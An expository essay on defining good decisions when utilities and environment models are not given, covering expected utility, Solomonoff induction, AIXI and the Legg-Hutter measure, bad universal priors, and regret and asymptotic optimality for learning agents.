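# Defining a good decision when preferences and a model of the environment are not given

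## What a good decision is when everything is given

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Most of the philosophers, economists and statisticians who work on it start by defining a good decision as one that maximises expected utility. Roughly, the decision-maker (the "agent") should take the available action with the best results on average, weighting each possible result by how likely it is.

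The definition is easy to apply when the actions, the probabilities and a measure of how good each result would be are given, but very often they are not. A student choosing a career has no list of the ways the next forty years might go, let alone their probabilities, and she may not know what she will want at the end of them. Most proposals for such cases keep part of the standard definition and replace the rest, so it helps to know the full definition.

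It needs a set of actions; a set of states, meaning the ways the world might be that affect the result and that the agent does not control; a probability P(s) for each state s; and a utility U(a, s), a number for how good the outcome is when the agent takes action a in state s. The expected utility of an action is then

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

An action's expected utility is its utility in each state, weighted by the probability of that state and summed over all states. The best action has the highest expected utility.

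Often the agent receives an observation, such as a sensor reading, before it acts. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, sets up the problem this way. The agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each state given the observation, puts these probabilities into the formula in place of P(s), and chooses as before. It no longer needs the observation itself, because the updated probabilities contain everything in it that is relevant to the choice.

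### Two acts and two states

Suppose act A yields 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, while act B yields 4 in both. Let p be the probability of state 1, and let utility equal the payoff. Then A has an expected utility of 10p and B has 4. At p = 0.5, A is better, with 5 to B's 4. At p = 0.4 the two are equal, and below 0.4 B is better.

The best act can change with the utilities even if p stays at 0.5. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many, which is why a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000 and a pauper should not. The square root is a simple utility function with this property. With it, A has an expected utility of 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58, and B has a utility of √4, or 2. B is better, and A would be better only if p were above about 0.63. So we can't say which act is best until both the probabilities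 and the utilities are fixed.

Taking square roots reversed the advice without changing the order of the payoffs, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine the best choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If walking dry and unburdened has a utility of 10, walking dry with the umbrella 5, and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is better, 4.4 against 4. The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes it.

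Averaging is also a kind of input. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from axioms about consistent preferences, but an agent could care about something other than the average. Simeone also treats a risk-averse agent that maximizes the utility it can count on with some fixed probability, say 90%. At p = 0.5, the agent can't count on getting anything from act A with 90% probability, while act B guarantees 4, so B is better whether or not one takes square roots. A becomes the better act only when p reaches 0.9.

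### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose the agent values payoffs at face value, picks A at p = 0.5, and state 2 comes up. It gets nothing, while B would have paid 4. Its decision was still right by the formula, which includes only what the agent could expect beforehand. As Edwards wrote in 1984, "A decision is therefore a bet", and one judges a bet by the stakes and the odds.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In the first experiment of *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 undergraduates rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. One case was a heart operation that would add about five years to a patient's life expectancy but kills 8% of those who have it. The physician's decision to operate received an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all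 the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70. The students had the same probabilities as the physician, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of his reasoning. The sample was small, but the bias appeared again in the later experiments, and the students whom Baron and Hershey asked about it agreed that outcomes ought not to count.

Outcomes don't change how good a past decision was, but they can still be useful evidence. Someone judging a decision without knowing what the decision-maker knew can treat a disaster as some evidence that the risk was visible in advance. An agent can also use outcomes to learn about odds it will face again. For example, by drawing cards from a deck of unknown make-up, it can learn how many are red.

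*Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a National Academies guide for managers, uses the poker term "resulting" for the mistake of judging a decision by its outcome. It describes the correct play as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. This is a little too simple because the size of the win also matters. At p = 0.45, act A does worse than act B more often than not, but it is still the better choice because its expected value is 4.5, compared with 4 for B.

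The guide's more useful point is that a good decision has to meet two separate requirements. It has to fit the facts, and it has to fit the values of whoever it is for. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example of an agent that meets only the second. A delivery drone has the harmless goal of dropping off a pizza, but its map mislabels a highway as the address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. This decision is good if the formula uses the drone's probabilities, but clearly not if it uses a passing driver's. Decision theorists disagree about whether P(s) should stand for the agent's own confidence, the confidence its evidence warrants, or objective chances, and the formula is compatible with all three.

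### Agents that act more than once

Most agents act many times, and their early actions affect what they can do later. Five terms describe this case. The *environment* is whatever turns the agent's past actions into its next observation; formally, it is usually a program or a probability distribution. The *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. A *reward* is a number in the agent's observation. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that the agent, or someone judging it, assigns to the possible environments before any observation.

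With these the old formula carries over almost unchanged. Policies take the place of acts, and environments take the place of states:

EU(π) = Σ_μ w(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the value that policy π can expect to achieve there.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small environment that shows why one has to compare whole policies. On each turn, the agent can take action 1, which gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, and so on. On any single turn, both actions have the same expected reward. But always taking action 1 has a total value of 1, while always taking action 2 has a total value of only 2/3, because each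 gamble also risks losing every later reward.

That calculation scores a history that stops early by the rewards collected up to then, but a utility function can value it differently. Wyeth and Hutter study agents that have a utility for each whole history instead of a reward from outside, so someone has to decide what a history that stops early is worth. If ending carried a one-off bonus of more than 1/3, the reckless policy would score higher, even though the environment would be the same.

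### What has to replace the missing inputs

So far, we have assumed that preferences and a model of the environment are given. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked what happens without that assumption. The paper was a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the field that took up the problem is called agent foundations. It seeks formal accounts of reasoning, goals and decisions that would hold for very capable agents. Soares and Fallenstein were concerned with machines more capable than the people checking them. Such machines may meet situations or find plans that no test included, so confidence in them would have to rest on understanding why they decide well. That requires first defining what it means to decide well.

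Their questions come to five, and the two-act example answered every one of them by fiat.

| Question | Answer in the two-act example |
|---|---|
| Which environments count as possible? | State 1 and state 2, nothing else |
| How much weight does each one get? | p and 1 − p |
| What score does an agent earn in each? | The payoff, or its square root |
| Which actions are available? | A and B |
| What would happen under each action? | Whatever the payoffs say |

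Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, points out that the weights determine which agents count as good. If all the weight is on a single environment, the top score goes to an agent that has that environment built in and has learned nothing. In the two-act case, "always choose A" is a perfect policy if all the weight is on state 1. The list of possible environments should also include the real one, which is hard to ensure. Physicists of past centuries, for example, would have listed Newtonian worlds and left out the real one.

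Two people could agree on every utility and still disagree about which decision procedure is better, because scoring a procedure involves other choices. In *Desiderata for decision theory*, Benson-Tilsen informally calls a decision procedure good if an agent using it gets highly valued outcomes in as many settings as possible, then lists the ways that standard can vary. We can compare the agent with every other policy or only with some class of rivals, allow it unlimited computing time or penalize it for each step, and judge how it does in practice or only where its performance settles in the long run.

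The list of actions can be incomplete, though it seems the safest of the five because an agent can do what its designers built it to do. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate designs, had to produce an oscillator. It used the circuit tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Nobody listing the available actions from a simplified model of a circuit board would have included that one.

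*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), a companion paper by the same two authors, deals mainly with the last question. The textbook set-up assumes that no state rules out any act, so every cell of the payoff table describes something that could happen. This assumption fails if the agent is a deterministic program running inside a deterministic world. A full description of that world includes the program, so it determines which act the program will take. To fill in the cell for any other act, one has to describe what would happen if the program did something it does not do in that world. Ordinary conditional probability cannot supply this description, because the other act has probability zero and conditioning on it is undefined. A statement about what would happen under an action that the agent may not take is a *counterfactual*, and Soares and Fallenstein held that no satisfactory theory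 of counterfactuals for such agents existed.

### Three senses of "not given"

It is easy to run together three different situations in which an input is missing, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, the fact exists but the agent does not know it. Suppose state 1 has a chance of 0.3, the organiser of the game knows this, and the agent has good reason to think the odds are even. If the payoffs are taken at face value, the organiser can see that B is the better act, while the agent reasonably picks A. More evidence would help the agent. Simeone's lecture notes are largely about this situation. In them, the agent has a finite record of past observations and the states that went with them, and must allow for the chance that such a small sample has misled it.

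In other cases the agent has probabilities and utilities, but the person evaluating it doesn't know them. Suppose an observer sees the agent choose B. The agent might value payoffs at face value and give state 1 a probability of 0.3, or it might consider the two states equally likely and value payoffs by their square roots. Either agent would choose B, so to tell which one she is watching, the observer needs more information about the agent, not about the states. Levine makes the general point that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a world model (the agent's picture of how its environment responds).

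Some inputs to a decision are missing because there is no fact to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that there may be no good answer to whether the life of an ascetic monk contains more good than the life of a happy libertine, although giving each a utility forces a comparison. Similarly, if someone turns down a bet on a coin that is never tossed, there may be no truth about whether she would have won. We can still assign a probability of one half to each side of the coin, but there is no such obvious substitute for the relative worth of the two lives. A designer who treats that worth as an unknown quantity may build a machine that looks for evidence that doesn't exist.

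A single input can be missing in more than one of these ways. A machine meant to serve someone may lack her utility function partly because she has not told it what she wants, and partly because she has no settled preference on some comparisons.

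## Scoring an agent over all computable environments

When an agent's environment is unknown, one option is to score the agent in every environment that a computer program could produce, giving more weight to simpler ones. Ray Solomonoff proposed a score of this kind for prediction in 1964, and Marcus Hutter extended it to action in 2000.

### Predicting a sequence

Solomonoff's agent only predicts. In the version Soares describes, an environment is a program that prints a string of bits, and on each turn the agent gives a probability that the next bit will be a 1. Its score for the turn is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit the program printed. With base-2 logarithms, the agent always loses one point for a 50% forecast. For a 99% forecast, it loses almost nothing if it is right and more than six points if it is wrong.

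The total score is a weighted sum over all programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. A program of N bits gets the weight 2^(−N), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit.

The usual argument for favouring short programs is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone continues with 10, which follows the formula 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Both formulas fit the data equally well, so a forecaster who prefers 10 needs some other reason, and simplicity is the obvious one.

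The ideal solution to this scoring problem is Solomonoff induction. It starts with the weights above, deletes each program whose output disagrees with the bits so far, and forecasts using the remaining weights. Suppose there were only three programs: one of length 1 that prints 0000…, one of length 2 that prints 0101…, and one of length 3 that prints 0011…. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. After a first bit of 0, all three survive, and the probability that the next bit is a 1 is 1/4 divided by 7/8, or about 0.29. If that bit is a 1, only the second program survives and every later forecast is correct.

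The full version includes all programs and can learn any computable pattern. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the bits come from any computable probability distribution, its forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The formal counterpart of a language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program written in its own code. A pattern that takes ten bits to describe on one such machine may take fifty on another. This hardly matters for prediction. Any universal machine can simulate any other by first running a translator (a compiler) of fixed length, so changing the machine adds at most that length to every program. For a sequence with no randomness, the number of wrong forecasts is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program that prints it. Changing the machine therefore changes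 the number of errors only by a constant, as Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

The constant can be large, though. On a machine whose shortest program is a million bits long, the bound guarantees nothing about the first million forecasts.

### From predicting to acting

In Hutter's version, the environment is a program that takes the agent's past actions and returns its next observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence, which they define informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal measure of a policy π is

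Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for environment μ (its *Kolmogorov complexity*) and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. This is the expected utility of a policy again, with 2^(−K(μ)) in place of the prior w(μ), so a single rule now supplies the probabilities that the textbook takes as given.

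The rule ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest regularities. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, also scores low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the rest. A crude learner scores higher than both by keeping a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, following the table 90% of the time and acting at random otherwise.

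A learner that also looks two steps ahead should do better still. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down on the next turn gives 16 times the reward that resting would have given on the turn of the climb. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs.

Because the measure is an average, it can also favour an agent whose choice turns out badly. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. The player gets the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. But the player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still call yes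 the more intelligent answer, for the same reason that a physician's decision can be right even if the patient dies. An environment with a special rule for round 13 takes more bits to describe than one without it, so it has less weight.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts with the weights 2^(−K(μ)) and updates them by Bayes' rule as observations come in. Before each action, it calculates the expected reward of every way it could act from then on, across all the environments still consistent with its observations, and takes the first step of the best one. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher average reward under the same prior, although it doesn't get the most reward in every environment. It also explores without any special instruction to do so, as long as it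 expects the information to bring more reward later than it gives up by exploring.

Nobody can build AIXI. No program can compute K for every environment, and Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that even a procedure that can revise its answer any number of times will not always settle on AIXI's choice. He also proved that such procedures exist for agents whose expected reward is within a chosen margin of AIXI's. Legg and Hutter call the incomputability of K the main drawback of their measure, but accept it because they wanted a definition and not a practical test. They compare the measure with the definition of a random sequence, which is useful to mathematicians even though no finite set of tests can establish that a sequence is random.

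### The rewards that fall outside the horizon

AIXI still takes some inputs as given, including the reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward with any continuous utility function over histories and prove that an optimal policy still exists, but someone has to supply the function.

Another is a rule for weighing rewards now against rewards later. The simplest is a horizon: the agent counts rewards over the next h steps and ignores later ones. Soares gives an example of how this can fail. Each time the agent presses a button, it loses 1 point immediately, gains 10 points h steps later, and loses 100 points one step after that. Each press loses 91 points overall, but the 100-point loss falls outside the horizon, so AIXI counts the press as a gain of 9. It learns exactly how the button works and keeps pressing it forever. One step after each press, the 100-point loss falls within the horizon,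 but AIXI can no longer prevent it, and another press still counts as a gain of 9.

A longer horizon would not help, because for any h there is a button with a longer delay. Discounting, where the weight of a reward shrinks with each step of delay, avoids the sharp cut-off but introduces a number that someone has to choose. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, an agent effectively plans about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter objected that this would give a range of definitions of intelligence when they wanted one, so they capped the total reward instead. Each environment then gives out its limited reward on its own schedule, and the agent adds it up. The cap works, but it also excludes any environment where good things could accumulate without limit.

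Genewein and colleagues accept that the trade-off has no unique solution for tasks without a fixed end, and that someone has to choose a scheme. How much to care about next year compared with next week depends on preferences, so this part of the utility function remains an input.

### Swapping the code lengths

The choice of machine matters much more for action than for prediction. Suppose there are just two environments, and that on some universal machine their shortest programs are 1 bit and 3 bits long. Their weights are then 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, so its score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4625. Agent B earns 0.2 and 1.0, so its score is 0.225. On a different machine, where the two program lengths are swapped, A scores 0.1625 and B scores 0.525, which reverses their ranking.

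| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score, lengths 1 and 3 | Score, lengths 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.225 | 0.525 |

Neither agent has changed, but B now scores much higher. The weight of each environment changed only by a factor of four. That would matter little to a predictor, because it receives the next bit whatever it forecasts, and a little data soon outweighs a fourfold bias.

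An agent that acts may never get the data that would correct its prior, because its observations depend on its actions, and it uses the prior to choose them. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI therefore learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of other actions. If its prior is wrong about those, the error can last forever. They used this to construct universal priors under which AIXI behaves absurdly.

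### Two bad priors

The first is the *indifference prior*, which works on an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. In the simplest case, the agent lives for one step and has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine on which every program begins with an extra bit. If the bit is 0, the rest of the program runs normally. If it is 1, the program receives the opposite of the action the agent chose. Every environment where action 0 is rewarded therefore has a counterpart of the same length where action 1 is rewarded. The two cancel out, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action. For a lifetime of m steps, the machine uses m extra bits, one for each action. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

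Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural. It has no program of m bits or fewer, and someone has to design it for a particular lifetime. If the agent lives longer than that, the result no longer holds.

The *dogmatic prior* is more worrying because it can be built to make AIXI follow any computable policy. Suppose the policy is "do nothing". Let ξ be the ordinary universal mixture, the average of all computable environments under the usual weights. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent does nothing. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.

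The new prior puts a weight of 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ, where ε is a small number. Every computable environment keeps some weight through ξ, so the new prior is still universal. With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 for ν and 0.05 for ξ, or about 0.909 and 0.091 of the total.

Suppose the agent has done nothing so far. Up to this point ν and ξ have made identical predictions, so none of its observations can have shifted those shares. If it now acts, it gets 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ (values here run from 0 to 1), so acting is worth at most

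0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 ≈ 0.091

If the agent keeps doing nothing, ν and ξ agree about the future as well as the past, so the value of doing nothing is whatever ξ alone predicts. As long as that value is more than 0.1, doing nothing is the better choice. The agent faces the same comparison on the next turn, with the same shares, so it continues to do nothing unless the value drops to 0.1 or below.

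The agent updates its beliefs and maximises expected reward correctly, even if ν is not the true environment. A single risky action followed by any positive reward would rule out ν, but the prior gives that action a very low expected reward.

The same construction makes AIXI fail at easy tasks. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise, and the favoured policy gets only every third bit right. That policy earns an average of 1/3, well above 0.1, so AIXI keeps following it and does worse than random guessing. If AIXI is choosing between slot machines, it can stay forever on any machine that pays something. It succeeds at predicting bits if it maximises only the current turn's reward, because penalties on later turns then don't affect its choice.

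Before these results, researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of why this is false in general.

This problem also affects the Legg-Hutter measure. AIXI has the top score only when it and the measure use the same machine. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores as close as one likes to the lowest possible score on someone else's measure. One can also keep AIXI fixed and choose a measure that gives it a low score, by finding AIXI's first action and putting nearly all the weight on an environment that gives reward 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. And for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal prior makes it almost the most intelligent policy. The choice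 of machine can therefore push almost any agent close to the top or the bottom, so the two-environment table was not an unusual case.

### Doing without weights

If the weights cause the trouble, a standard without weights, such as *Pareto optimality*, might be safer. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever universal prior it has, which looked like a guarantee that did not depend on the machine.

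Unfortunately, every other policy is Pareto optimal too. With only two environments, the standard would rule out an agent C that earned 0.1 in the first and 0.05 in the second, because agent A earns more in both. But the class of all computable environments is so large that, for any other agent, it contains an environment where C earns more.

Leike and Hutter's proof starts with any policy and any rival that does better in some environment. Since their results differ, they must choose different actions after some history. The proof then constructs an environment that reproduces that history and gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's next action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't dominate the first policy. The construction needs only a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy isn't.

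Each of these environments needs only a finite number of internal states, so the standard still fails when the list is limited to fairly simple environments. We seem to need either a choice of weights or a much stronger restriction on which environments count.

### The search for a natural machine

The bad priors come from machines that no one would choose in good faith, so one possible repair is to find the natural machine and use only that one.

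In 2010, Markus Müller made the most ambitious attempt to identify the simplest universal machines. He imagined moving at random from one machine to another, with a move more likely when the compiler between the two is short. If the process settled into a stable pattern, the machines it visited most often could reasonably be called the simplest. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but say it failed because no stable pattern exists.

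A more modest idea is to accept only machines that have short compilers to and from an agreed reference machine. This would exclude the indifference prior for a long lifetime, since running the original machine on the one that produces this prior takes about m extra bits. It might not exclude the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, Leike and Hutter's bound on the compiler for running the original machine on the dogmatic one is only 4 bits. The compiler in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured policy, but the description of "do nothing" is about as short as a policy's description can be. Someone would also still have to choose the reference machine.

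*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats the choice of universal machine as a choice of encoding, because two machines that use the same encoding scheme behave identically. People may find it easier to agree on a natural encoding than on a natural machine, though the treatise does not claim that this solves the problem. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) takes the universe as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This removes the arbitrary choice, but an agent that doesn't yet know the laws of physics could hardly calculate with such a prior.

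Solomonoff thought the search for an objective machine was misguided. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, he had found one and dismissed it because it contained no prior information, which he considered necessary for induction. On this view, a designer chooses a machine to tell the agent what she already knows. I find this convincing as an account of what the machine does, but accepting it means giving up on a standard that two people with different background knowledge would both have to accept.

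### A relative standard

Legg and Hutter recognized part of the problem in 2007, acknowledging that changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher and that no elegant solution existed. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. The later results do not refute this, since they rely on specially constructed machines. But the agent that goes wrong in them is AIXI, so they do show that high intelligence alone does not protect an agent from the effects of the choice of machine.

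One can also defend the dogmatic agent's behaviour. If someone had strong reason to think that any departure from routine would be punished forever, keeping to the routine would be wise. An agent that tested every such threat would not last long in a world where some of them were real. The fault lies in the prior, and no rule for choosing actions can guarantee good results from an arbitrarily bad prior. This seems right to me, but the universal prior was supposed to save the designer from having to find a good one.

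*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection to the weights. It supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for weighting them. The objection would have some force even if everyone agreed on a machine. Success at predicting simple sequences is a reason to try simple hypotheses first, but it does not by itself justify giving more weight to an agent's performance in simple environments when most of the environments we care about are complicated.

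Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only as a relative theory, which defines the best policy once someone has chosen the machine. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues (most of them at Google DeepMind, and including both Legg and Hutter), uses the measure in roughly this way. It treats intelligence as a continuum of Legg-Hutter scores, with human-level AI at one point, superintelligence far above it, and AIXI at the end. But the paper says its use of the score "is not literal", and its working definitions compare AI with people. Human-level AI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

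They describe the universal prior as motivated from first principles rather than arbitrary. That is fair for the general form of the rule, in which each extra bit halves the weight, but not for the choice of machine, which they later concede may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest training a predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources. They also discuss the complaint that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in ours. They reply that one could shorten the list of environments only by making strong assumptions about which ones to keep.

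## Regret and eventual optimality for agents that learn

The choice of weights in the Legg-Hutter average can change which agent scores highest. Another standard needs no weights because it judges the agent in each environment separately. It compares the reward the agent earns with the reward the best policy for that environment would earn, and a good agent must do well by this comparison in every environment under consideration.

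### Regret

The shortfall is the agent's *regret*. For a policy π in an environment μ over T steps,

R(T) = (highest expected total reward of any policy in μ) − (expected total reward of π in μ)

The best policy for μ can have μ built in, but a learner has to try things out, so it will nearly always have some regret. The usual requirement is that regret be *sublinear*, which means that the average regret per step, R(T)/T, shrinks to 0 as T grows, though total regret may keep rising.

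Leike gives an example with two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. Suppose an agent plays the bad machine on turns 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good one on all other turns. It has lost 10 points by turn 1,000 and 20 by turn 1,000,000, so its regret is sublinear. An agent that picks a machine at random every turn has lost about 500 points by turn 1,000 and 500,000 by turn 1,000,000, so its average loss stays at about 0.5 points per turn.

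Learning theorists call a class of environments *learnable* if a single learning algorithm keeps regret sublinear in all of them. Slot machines with fixed odds are learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains that it is enough to play the machine with the best average so far and try the others less and less often.

The same essay shows that the choice of prior matters little here. Someone still has to choose a countable list of environments, but the prior can be any that gives each of them positive weight. As the agent gets more time to learn, its average regret under that prior vanishes exactly when its regret in each environment vanishes. The weights do affect how fast the average vanishes, because an environment with a weight of one in a million adds almost nothing to it even if the agent does badly there for a very long time.

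### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors on its first turn, and the door it chooses locks behind it. From then on, it gets a reward of 1 every turn if it chose the good door and 0 if it chose the other. The good door is on the left in environment L and on the right in environment R. The agent can't see anything beforehand that distinguishes L from R. Hutter used an example of this kind in 2005.

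Let q be the probability that the agent picks the left door. Its expected regret over T steps is (1 − q)T in L and qT in R. These add up to T, so the larger is at least T/2, which is what a coin toss gives in both environments. No policy therefore has sublinear regret in both, so no class that contains both is learnable, including the class of all computable environments.

A smarter agent would do no better, because any agent learns which environment it is in only after the first step, too late to use that knowledge. If the doors stayed open, the agent could try the left one, switch if it got 0, and lose at most one point in total.

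The bad door is a *trap*, an irreversible mistake that prevents the agent from reaching good outcomes afterward. To choose sensibly between the doors, the agent needs a prior probability that the good one is on the left, although regret seemed not to require a prior. If that probability is 0.7, always going left has an expected regret of 0.3T and always going right has 0.7T.

### Doing as well as possible from here

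*Asymptotic optimality* avoids this by comparing policies from the agent's current history onward. Given the history up to step t, let V* be the highest expected value of any policy from that point on, and let V^π be the expected value of the agent's own policy. Both values discount later rewards and lie between 0 and 1. The agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap V* − V^π shrinks to 0 as t grows in every environment in the class.

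An agent behind the bad door passes the test. It expects 0, but any other policy would also yield 0 in expectation from that position, so the gap is 0 from the second turn on.

Asymptotic optimality has several versions, which differ in what must shrink. Under *strong* asymptotic optimality, the gap goes to 0 with probability 1. Under the *weak* version, the average of the gaps over all steps so far goes to 0 with probability 1. Under asymptotic optimality *in mean*, the expected gap goes to 0. An agent that is optimal in mean can keep making bad mistakes forever if their probability shrinks to 0, and a weakly optimal agent can do so if the share of time they take up shrinks to 0.

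AIXI has none of these properties. Laurent Orseau proved that no agent that simply maximises expected reward under a prior can be asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, however good the prior. He attributed this to the "good enough effect", in which the agent at some point calculates that more exploration would probably lose more reward than it gains, and permanently stops exploring.

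Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a small case. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it never pays. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2, gives "from the very first step" 1/4, and spreads the rest over later starting dates. Its discount factor is 0.9. If it tries action 1 on the first step and goes back to action 0 after a failure, its expected value is

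1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 1/2 ≈ 0.59

which is better than the 0.5 it would get by never trying. Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. The probability of "never" has risen to 102/103, and one more try is worth at most

102/103 × 0.9 × 1/2 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.46

Taking action 0 gives the agent no new evidence about action 1, so the calculation never changes and the agent never tries action 1 again. If action 1 starts giving a reward of 1 at step 500, the agent still keeps taking action 0 for a reward of 1/2.

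### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, keeps the agent exploring. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if that environment were the true one for one *effective horizon*, a period long enough to cover most of the future it cares about. It then updates its probabilities on everything it has seen and draws again.

In the example above, after the failure at step 100, the agent still assigns a total probability of 1/103 to environments where action 1 starts giving reward later. This probability doesn't fall while the agent keeps taking action 0. Over time, the chance that a draw picks an environment where action 1 should already be giving reward therefore approaches 1/103. The agent eventually tries action 1, and the first try after step 500 succeeds.

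Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the method is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment. Roughly, if the agent draws an environment that is too rosy, its rewards disappoint it and it learns. If it draws one that is too gloomy, it may learn nothing at that moment. But the true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps returning to policies that suit it, and the good rewards they bring count against the gloomy alternatives. (The actual proof is statistical, because in a random environment a disappointing reward may just be bad luck.)

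The theorem holds for Thompson sampling with any prior that gives the true environment some weight. Even the dogmatic prior can't prevent eventual optimality, though a prior can delay it a great deal. Leike and colleagues point out that if nearly all the weight is on the universal mixture, Thompson sampling will behave like AIXI most of the time.

It is not strongly optimal, because once it starts on an unpromising course of action, it continues until its next draw, even when switching would bring more reward, and such episodes never stop entirely. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that is strongly optimal as long as its planning horizon stays bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so.

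### When mistakes can be repaired

An asymptotically optimal agent may lose almost everything before it learns to act well. To get from asymptotic optimality to low regret, Leike adds a condition on the environment called *recoverability*. The condition compares an agent that follows the worst possible policy for the first t − 1 steps and then switches to the best one with an agent that follows the best policy throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference between what they can expect from step t onwards shrinks to 0 as t grows.

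The two-door environments fail this test because the difference stays at 1. A finite environment passes if the agent can always get from any state to any other and looks further ahead as it gets older. With a fixed discount factor, such an environment can fail, because a ten-step detour takes up the same share of the agent's discounted future however late it comes.

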